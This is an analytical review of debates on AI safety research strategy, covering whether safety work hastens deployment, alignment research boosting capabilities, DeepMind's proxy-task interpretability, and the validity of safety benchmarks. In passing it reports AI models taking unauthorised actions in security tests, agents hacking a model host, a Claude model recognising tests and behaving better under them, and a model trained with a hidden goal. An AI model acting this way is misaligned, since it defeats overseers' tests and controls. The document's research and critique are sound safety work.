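Another commenter discussed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's argument. Carlsmith was expected to work on the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought a poor document was extremely unlikely to make Anthropic slow down, so that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with worse instructions.

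Dai replied to a similar objection by restricting the argument to safety problems that are likely to hold up deployment. This keeps the argument valid but makes it much harder to use. To call a project harmful, a critic has to know that a company would have waited for the project's results before deploying, as well as that those results are easy to see or measure.

In 2026, two AI companies responded to highly visible problems by pausing some training for weeks, which is some evidence about this. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It then resumed most of it under new safeguards. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause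 in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In November Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous uses.

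The pause on releases closely fits Dai's first premise. Developers can measure how often a classifier misses a dangerous request, and anyone who helps Anthropic improve its classifiers probably brings the next release forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. If that is right, Anthropic could meet all its own conditions and still release a model with serious problems unsolved.

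But a company that holds back a release may still be using the model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, which many employees no longer believe can be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician has nevertheless used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. So h may be fairly high for public release and much lower for internal use. If the greatest danger comes from what a model does inside the company, or from its help in building the next model, better misuse classifiers won't do much to hasten it.

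The waits also seem to delay dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the six-week delay. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the invented model, three days reduce risk by about 0.06 points, so a very small safety benefit would outweigh losing them. Dai's own list of hidden problems includes the possibility that short pauses are worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, in which case safety work that shortens an already short pause does little harm.

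Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is waiting. On StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage. Waiting may also cost less than leaders fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, although one jump is weak evidence about what a year's wait would cost.

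Longer waits would probably need a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. One of Amodei's proposals is to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a law would turn Dai's first premise into a rule. It would reduce risk from visible problems, but every improvement a regulator could verify would also bring the next model closer.

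A fixed waiting period would avoid this, because solving a visible problem wouldn't shorten it. Safety researchers could work on whatever they liked without reducing the time available to others. Amodei also suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

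### Other people's bad reactions, and problems that come first

Wentworth has a low opinion of most work on visible problems but was suspicious of Dai's reason for opposing it. Dai's argument follows a familiar pattern in which someone makes a real improvement, other people respond badly, and the conclusion is that nobody should make the improvement. Wentworth didn't claim that this pattern proves the argument wrong. Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has the same pattern, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous.

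Dai is right that harm can come through other people's choices. But Wentworth's suspicion is reasonable in practice, because their reactions are hard to predict. In the invented model, the work does good if h is 0.3 and harm if h is 0.5, and nobody can estimate h that precisely.

Wentworth worries more that work on visible problems makes the hidden ones worse. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. A model trained this way might learn to give answers that look right to the raters, which would make its remaining faults harder to find.

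In a footnote, Dai describes a defence of RLHF by Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI. Christiano's defence is that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can solve a hidden one, and that aligning current models could give them the knowledge and skills to align systems whose work people can't check. In the invented model, the visible work makes up for the year lost to earlier deployment if it raises the rate of solving hidden problems from 0.2 to 0.25. Dai questions how far the harder problem depends on the easier one, and would ask Christiano whether there are still less visible problems that would be better to work on. The defence is more convincing for the oversight of advanced AI than for the philosophical problems on Dai's list, since it's hard to see how practice with RLHF would help with those.

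Dai says that work on a hidden problem can go from good to harmful once leaders notice the problem, and that people should then try to move on to something else. A commenter replied that if leaders come to understand a problem gradually, trying to solve it may be one of the best ways to help them understand it. For instance, a failed attempt to stop a model from deceiving its testers may convince an executive that deception is a real problem. If understanding does develop gradually, there would be no clear point at which to stop working on the problem.

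People also disagree about which problems leaders can already see. Another commenter thought this was the real disagreement between Dai and researchers who do technical work on current systems. Those researchers think many technical problems are still hidden from executives and policymakers, and they want to have solutions ready by the time leaders notice. In their view, a technical project with a benchmark can be the kind of work on hidden problems that Dai recommends.

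### Whether alignment research sped up AI

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a history relevant to Christiano's defence. He argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that they justified this as safety work.

OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to language models as a first step toward methods for overseeing more capable systems. Others worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest. ChatGPT used ideas and techniques from both projects, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, persuaded DeepMind to take large language models seriously, and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described a general language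 assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the company was inventing the assistant to have something to align.

Some researchers also argued that rapid progress now would use up the easy advances, making later progress slower and safer. Ngo replies that people made this argument about algorithms, investment and almost every other input to AI, and that this left little to limit progress later.

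This harm can occur even if leaders wouldn't have waited for the visible problems to be solved. RLHF made language models more useful, so companies had more reason to build them. People disagree about how much difference it made. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo points to an OpenAI result in which raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo that the smaller model may have learned the tastes of those particular raters. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed in a reply to Christiano that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, mostly because of RLHF.

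Ngo also cites Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, saying it had no RLHF and gave fairly unhinged answers. This supports the claim that RLHF made chatbots usable. But Microsoft released Sydney anyway, which is evidence against Dai's first premise.

RLHF was supposed to lead to principled ways for people to check the work of more capable systems. Ngo says these largely never came, and this is the part of Ngo's history that most damages Christiano's defence. If so, the visible work brought deployment forward without doing much for the hidden problem. This is one former insider's judgement, and it relies partly on memory and on guesses about other people's motives. Ngo has retracted a claim about Amodei's unwillingness to hold back a paper, and isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

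In a reply, Jan Kulveit of the research group ACS said that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, but didn't publish the ideas because they seemed likely to advance capabilities. Kulveit thinks that publishing might have made the group larger and its members better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding. Another commenter answered that anyone who believes AI might kill everyone should gladly accept those losses. Kulveit replied that most people can't make such sacrifices for long without finding reasons to believe that the better-paid work is harmless. Kulveit would rather change the incentives than rely on sacrifice. But it isn't clear how a funder could reward a group for ideas it kept to itself, since the funder would have to see the ideas to know that they were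 worth withholding.

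## The argument that measurable progress shows a problem can be solved

In his critical comment on Wentworth's post, dated 29 December 2024, Thomas Kwa argues that choosing problems by tractability does harm only if researchers can't choose by relevance as well. Bob, who has small results on debate, may be doing what he should.

Kwa's main reason is that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Wentworth refers readers to several lists of these problems, all different. Paul Christiano has written 27 disagreements with the list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. Some of the variation could be harmless, since each theorist may have noticed a different part of the same difficulty, but 27 disagreements are hard to explain that way. If most theorists are wrong about the hard part, a researcher who commits to one theorist's view may spend years on an irrelevant problem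 or a doomed approach.

Kwa guesses that persisting with stalled agendas has been as big a problem in alignment as streetlighting. Many of the plans leading alignment researchers had in 2018 have made little progress. Kwa also thinks decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, should probably not take up around 30% of the field's effort.

Outsiders can't easily tell a stalled research agenda from a slow one. Another commenter pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. These examples are poor evidence about the odds of success, because the two are remembered for patience that paid off, and most people who spent ten years on a wrong idea are forgotten. Wentworth's Alice recognised within months, without any metric, that she was getting nowhere. Kwa worries about researchers with worse judgement than Alice, and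 a test that their idea could fail would help them stop.

Kwa also defends simplification, which is an ordinary way to solve a hard problem. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem will try a special case first. Carol might be doing the same when she adds an assumption to make her problem manageable. The value of her simplification depends on whether it preserves the original difficulty and whether she later removes the assumption. If she assumes that sensors are trustworthy, she has removed the difficulty. She could instead build a small system that can tamper with its sensors, and keep her own true record of events. That would give her something to measure without removing the difficulty.

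Kwa accepts that some streetlighting is harmful, so the argument doesn't commit Kwa to funding whatever scores well. Kwa blames the harmful work more on incentives than on a shortage of clever people, and the proposed remedies include paying researchers more for results that are hard to evaluate. Kwa agrees with Wentworth that the present rewards are wrong, but disagrees about how much of the resulting work is useless.

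### An earlier case for experiments

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had already made this defence in 2022, before ChatGPT, in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They argued that safety researchers should learn from the machine-learning community, which is unusually good at solving technical problems and relies heavily on metrics to do it. They also argued that pre-paradigmatic research, meaning work in areas without agreed methods or standards, doesn't scale to many researchers.

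Benchmarks make it easier for a field to grow, because a newcomer can reject everyone's theories and still find a method that works better. In conceptual alignment theory, a newcomer has to absorb a particular thinker's view of the problem before contributing anything, and may need that thinker's approval to know whether the contribution is any good. If the field needs thousands of researchers quickly, benchmarks have a real advantage, provided they measure something that matters.

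Hendrycks and Woodside offered their approach as a complement to existing ones. They also worried about safety projects that speed up AI in general, and wanted more attention to regulation, social pressures and safety culture, which they considered badly neglected. So someone can defend metrics for technical work and still think institutional work is worthwhile.

### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

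By December 2025, researchers who had changed their own work because of the argument had published a more detailed version of it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of human-level AI go well. It then looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about how close they were to the North Star.

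The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate fell unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, that was associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The North Star is to stop future models from acting differently under test. Nobody can experiment on those models yet, so the proxy is to suppress the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

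Even this proxy could be misleading. If the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaving, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but says researchers have to check for it.

The team wanted proxy tasks because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to a concept people can understand. For much of 2024, the team judged its autoencoders by how accurate the approximation was for a given number of entries. New designs reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, and the team couldn't say what the reduction meant for anyone trying to understand a model.

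So Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose, a task that isn't itself about interpretability. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. The test set included jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

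A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single dictionary entry couldn't fit its training examples. One using about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders helped the team notice formatting quirks that a detector could have used as a shortcut, though Smith and colleagues thought they could have found these by simpler means.

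One bad result wouldn't have changed the team's direction, but other groups were finding much the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. The team cut back its research on autoencoders but still considers them useful for discovering things about a model that nobody had thought to look for.

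This history supports testing methods on real tasks, but it weakens the broader claim that measurable progress shows a problem can be solved. Research on sparse autoencoders had a precise metric that kept improving. The history also shows that streetlighting and persisting with a stalled agenda, which Kwa treats as separate failures, can happen together, because a rising score gives people a reason to continue with an approach that isn't working.

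### What critics answered

Google DeepMind advises researchers to limit open-ended exploration to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. Richard Ngo objected that this way of thinking steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained how their theories would change the world before developing them, and a rule that work should be useful within ten years might have stopped them from trying.

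The team had expected this objection and wrote that it "might be true". It wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. Wentworth has nearly the opposite worry, that funding pushes researchers toward small results they can show. Both could be right about different researchers, since a secure team inside a large company is free to pursue what fascinates it and a newcomer on a six-month grant isn't. The team admits it finds the balance within interpretability hard to judge.

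Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI without solving alignment. Ngo puts the chance of disaster below 50%, and didn't claim that everyone will die unless somebody first understands intelligence from first principles. But Ngo thinks only principled scientific work is reliably good. Engineering fixes might help or do harm, and Ngo would rather not depend on luck. Shah agrees that they could backfire, but thinks that together they substantially reduce risk. Proxy tasks can't resolve this disagreement, because both would accept that a method had passed its test and still disagree about its effect on the world.

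*In Defense of Curiosity*, by the computer scientist David Bau (2025), compares pragmatic interpretability to the workshops of Murano, near Venice, which in 1600 made lenses for spectacles. Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass, built a telescope, and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter.

A reader objected that this made Galileo sound idle, when he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. Another reader's comment supports the other side. It said Galileo was curious about Jupiter because the telescope might definitely answer questions that people had only speculated about. On that reading, Galileo chose a question because he had just become able to measure something about it, though the question wouldn't have passed a test of usefulness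 to the Senate.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who had earlier defended some streetlighting in reply to Wentworth, defends the attempt to understand networks fully. Gao agrees that a field needs good empirical feedback and says that this work already has it. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each made up of 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao notes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the group trains new models designed to be easier to interpret.

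Gao also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics devised so far. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics and try to move gradually to stronger ones. This creates a bad incentive, since a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than one that met a looser standard years ago. Gao's answer is that the field should value rigour more. That is a sensible wish, but a field can still appear to make faster progress by choosing a weaker metric, and a reader who sees only the scores won't notice.

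In 2026 two other critics disagreed about how serious these dangers are. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that understanding a model and changing its behaviour are separate goals, and that the one with the clearer score displaces the other. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* approves of DeepMind's change of direction but complains that the team never explained how to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking its goal. The team does recommend that researchers regularly try to break their own tests. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could score perfectly on a benchmark while missing real deception. Researchers can test for that flaw once they have thought of it, but the complaint is about flaws that nobody has thought of.

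### The inference with invented numbers

Whether being able to measure progress on a problem is evidence that it can be solved is a question about probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 equally important safety problems and researchers can solve 20 of them in time. Of those 20, 14 (70%) have a usable measure of progress, as do 24 (30%) of the other 80.

| | Solvable in time | Not solvable in time | Chance of being solvable |
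|---|---|---|---|
| Usable measure | 14 | 24 | 37% |
| No usable measure | 6 | 56 | 10% |

A funder who knows nothing about a problem should put the chance that it can be solved in time at 20%. That chance rises to 37% if the problem has a usable measure and falls to 10% if it doesn't, so the defenders are right that measurability is a good sign. But most measurable problems still can't be solved in time, and a funder who backed only measurable problems would miss 6 of the 20 that can.

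The result comes from the gap between 70% and 30%. Multiplying the starting odds of 20 to 80 by 70/30 gives 14 to 24. If both kinds of problem offered a usable measure equally often, having one would be no evidence either way. Nobody has estimated these shares for AI safety, and estimating them from problems already solved would probably exaggerate the gap. Working out what to measure is often part of solving a problem, so solved problems look more measurable in hindsight than they did at the start.

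Even with the gap, a funder has to consider how many people are already working on each problem. Suppose the measurable problem has 100 people and the other has 10, and that the value of adding one more person falls in proportion to the number already there. The next person is then worth 37/100, or 0.37, on the measurable problem and 10/10, or about 1, on the other, so adding them to the less promising problem is about 2.6 times as valuable. The next person would be equally valuable on either problem if the measurable one had 3.8 times as many people, or 1.9 times as many if the other problem were twice as important.

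Estimates of how many people work on interpretability are rough. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of DeepMind, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability, the approach DeepMind takes, had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people. If both are about right, DeepMind can reasonably call its approach neglected within interpretability, but this doesn't show that interpretability is neglected compared with other kinds of safety work.

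The inference fails completely if the measure tracks a project's output and has little to do with risk. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew what a good method should find. Three of the four leading designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Researchers can produce a score like that whether or not the problem is solvable. If such scores made 70% of the hopeless problems look measurable too, a funder who saw a score would be back at the original 20%.

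A problem may also lack a measure because nobody has tried to build one. Suppose that, in the example, people have built measures for only half the problems that could have them. Then 13 of the 81 problems without a measure are solvable, or 16% instead of 10%. In a new area where nobody has tried to build measures, the lack of one is no evidence that a problem can't be solved.

To test methods for finding hidden goals in AI systems, researchers trained a model to have a secret goal, then asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. Google DeepMind considers this a valuable but imperfect proxy task. The colleagues had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could sometimes find the answer through an elaborate search of the text. The test still turned a vague aim into a task people could fail, and someone had to spend time and money designing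 it before anyone could compare methods.

When the available proxy tasks are very poor, the team thinks it is usually best to wait for more capable models. For example, the team considers detecting deception extremely important in models that reason in numbers instead of readable words, but it doesn't know what those models will look like. Waiting has worked at least once. People had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they recognised a test, but clear examples appeared only in 2025. The risk is that a problem becomes measurable only shortly before it becomes dangerous, leaving little time to work on it.

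### Whether low tractability can be self-fulfilling

Some defenders of policy work think that pessimism about its tractability is self-fulfilling. One of them argues that people invest less in policy because they expect it to be less tractable than technical research, and that the lack of investment then makes it less tractable. The same person suggests that the effective altruism movement may look down on the humanities or may lack excellent policy people, and proposes recruiting specialists who recently lost their jobs at agencies such as USAID.

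Part of this comes from confusing total results with results per unit of effort. If policy work gets a tenth as much money as technical work and produces a tenth of the results, it is just as productive per dollar, and a funder who calls it intractable has misread the record. Under ordinary diminishing returns, pessimism should even be self-correcting, because each person who leaves makes the next person's contribution more valuable, as in the example with 100 and 10 people.

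Pessimism can be self-fulfilling when a project needs a critical mass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bill has a 2% chance of passing if fewer than eight groups campaign for it and a 40% chance if eight or more do. If there are only three groups, a funder considering a fourth will correctly conclude that it would add nothing. A funder who keeps judging applicants one at a time could turn all of them down, accurately each time, and the bill would probably fail for lack of funding. Funding five groups together would raise its chance of passing by 38 percentage points, or nearly 8 per group.

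A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued, roughly, that people dismiss a pause in AI development as unrealistic because it has too little political support, but large political changes have often looked impossible until one group's change of mind set off many others. In the commenter's view, the level of support before such a cascade is a poor guide to where it will end. This is plausible but hard to test, because a hopeless campaign would also have little support, and its supporters could also say that the cascade hadn't started yet.

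Technical problems can suffer in the same way. Ngo worries that young researchers will give up on understanding intelligence before they know what they are giving up. If a difficult theory needs a community to develop it and check its members' work, a funder who judges each theorist separately may never discover what the group could have done. The need for critical mass is a reason to fund several people or organisations at once for several years, and to decide in advance what result would count as failure. Without a definition of failure, the same argument would justify funding any stalled agenda indefinitely.

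## The case for better measures, and what today's safety scores capture

A poor measure can mislead a whole team. Google DeepMind's researchers found this when their sparse autoencoders kept improving on a measure that nobody could connect to understanding a model. Many people who build benchmarks think the answer is to measure better. If they are right, researchers can fix the problem the critics found, so it is a weaker reason to move money away from measurable work.

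Whether they are right depends partly on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the property it is named after. It also depends on coverage, because accurate tests are of little use if none covers the worst risks.

### Safety or general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for one failure of validity. Larger models trained on more data do better at almost everything. If they also do better on a safety benchmark, a developer can raise its safety score just by building a more capable model, then advertise the gain as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing. Dan Hendrycks, who had defended benchmarks in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, was a co-author.

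The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The team rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

Next they reduced each row to one number, a weighted sum of the twelve columns. Principal component analysis finds the weights (with squares adding up to 1) that make the models' sums differ as much as possible. Those weights are the first principal component, and the sum is the model's capability score:

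capability score of model i = w1·z(i,1) + w2·z(i,2) + … + w12·z(i,12)

Here z(i,j) is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wj is the weight of that benchmark. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so it is a fair summary of how well a model does at exam-like tasks.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

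ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

For comparison, students' mathematics scores on the two main US college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

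| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; researchers use it to study oversight of very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by an AI model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
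| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common tests of alignment with human preferences, and people prefer smarter assistants. MT-Bench scores also had a 79.8% correlation with the amount of compute used in training, so a developer could generally raise its score by training with more compute. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse.

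Ren and colleagues say that intuition is a poor guide to these results. ANLI, an older test made up of examples that people wrote to fool the language models of the time, correlated with capability at 81.5%, while resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively. Yet the two seem alike, since both involve somebody trying to trick the model, and one could argue in both cases that resisting rare attacks is different from being capable.

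They found an even sharper contrast between two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A measure based directly on the gap between confidence and accuracy had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation. Suppose one model is 95% sure of every answer and right 95% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, which measure average squared error, differ: 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the first and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for the second. That difference is useful in a forecasting contest, where knowing more should count, but misleading for anyone who wants to know whether a model is honest about its own uncertainty.

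These are good examples, but they don't test anyone's ability to predict, because Ren and colleagues wrote the intuitive arguments for and against each research area themselves. Even so, they conclude that alignment theory, the kind of reasoning Soares relies on, is counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research. This doesn't follow, because verbal arguments could predict benchmark correlations badly and still identify real dangers, and none of these benchmarks was designed to detect a sharp left turn.

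### What a correlation can't show

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If TruthfulQA does measure truthfulness, models will become more truthful as companies make them more capable, and safety researchers can work on something else. Ren and colleagues advise them to choose problems that persist or get worse as models grow. A researcher can also test a safety method by comparing the same model before and after, which holds capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues agree, but they don't expect researchers to keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular. For instance, early research on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

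A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score for resisting jailbreaks.

Weak models can also look safe because they are incompetent. AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks with several steps, and an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm and two other benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score. But it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless on R-Judge, which tests whether models can judge the safety of agents' actions from records of them.

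With so few models, correlations can also arise by chance. If 26 models were independent, two unrelated rankings of them would show a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty, and models from the same family are far from independent. Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models.

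### Retests on newer models

The exact percentages in *Safetywashing* describe models from 2024 and earlier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They got similar results for models released before and after October 2024. They left out benchmarks that need human graders or several turns of conversation, so their study doesn't update the *Safetywashing* figures for Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench.

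Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is said to measure. If the labels are accurate, two bias benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark do. Capability benchmarks with the same label did rank models similarly. But safety benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with others of the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative.

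BBQ, a bias benchmark, shows how this can happen. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't tell us. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias benchmarks. It is also often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

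Benchmarks in which an AI model grades free-form answers also tended to agree with one another, whatever they were meant to measure. In one analysis, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Desai and colleagues do not conclude from this that the benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several different things.

Other recent results make the relationship between safety scores and capability look less stable than it did in 2024. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are toward dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of only about 10% between general capability and safety. Wang and colleagues found a 60% correlation between a model's knowledge and its ability to complete ordinary tasks. Knowledge had a correlation of −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, but −16% after they added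 newer ones. Its correlation with resisting jailbreaks went from 8% to 34%. Chance could account for both changes. Some safety benchmarks still mainly measure capability, but a benchmark's correlation from 2024 may not hold for today's models.

Averaging the benchmarks into one safety score doesn't help. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and found that a single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation, compared with 77% for three. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested models on freshly generated attacks, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of about −4% with the ranking from a combined safety score. The combined score mixed tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of content moderation. Models that refused firmly scored badly on the moderation tests because they produced little text to flag. The refusal tests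 on their own agreed with the results from the new attacks.

Sometimes the fault is in the arithmetic. R-Judge uses a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 1.054/1.527, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe records gives the program 0.5, as it should. Supporters of better measures have this sort of fault in mind, and fixing it takes almost no effort.

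### Definitions and severity

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Definitions of alignment targets such as "harmlessness" were often among them. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

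Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review concerned alignment, so it can't show that safety benchmarks are worse than others. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. Missing error bars are easy to fix, but a contested definition may not be, because people who disagree about what counts as harm will also disagree about a test of harmlessness, however well built.

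Safety benchmarks also tend to treat all failures alike. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity levels. Safety engineers in other fields combine the probability of a failure with its severity.

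As a first step, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

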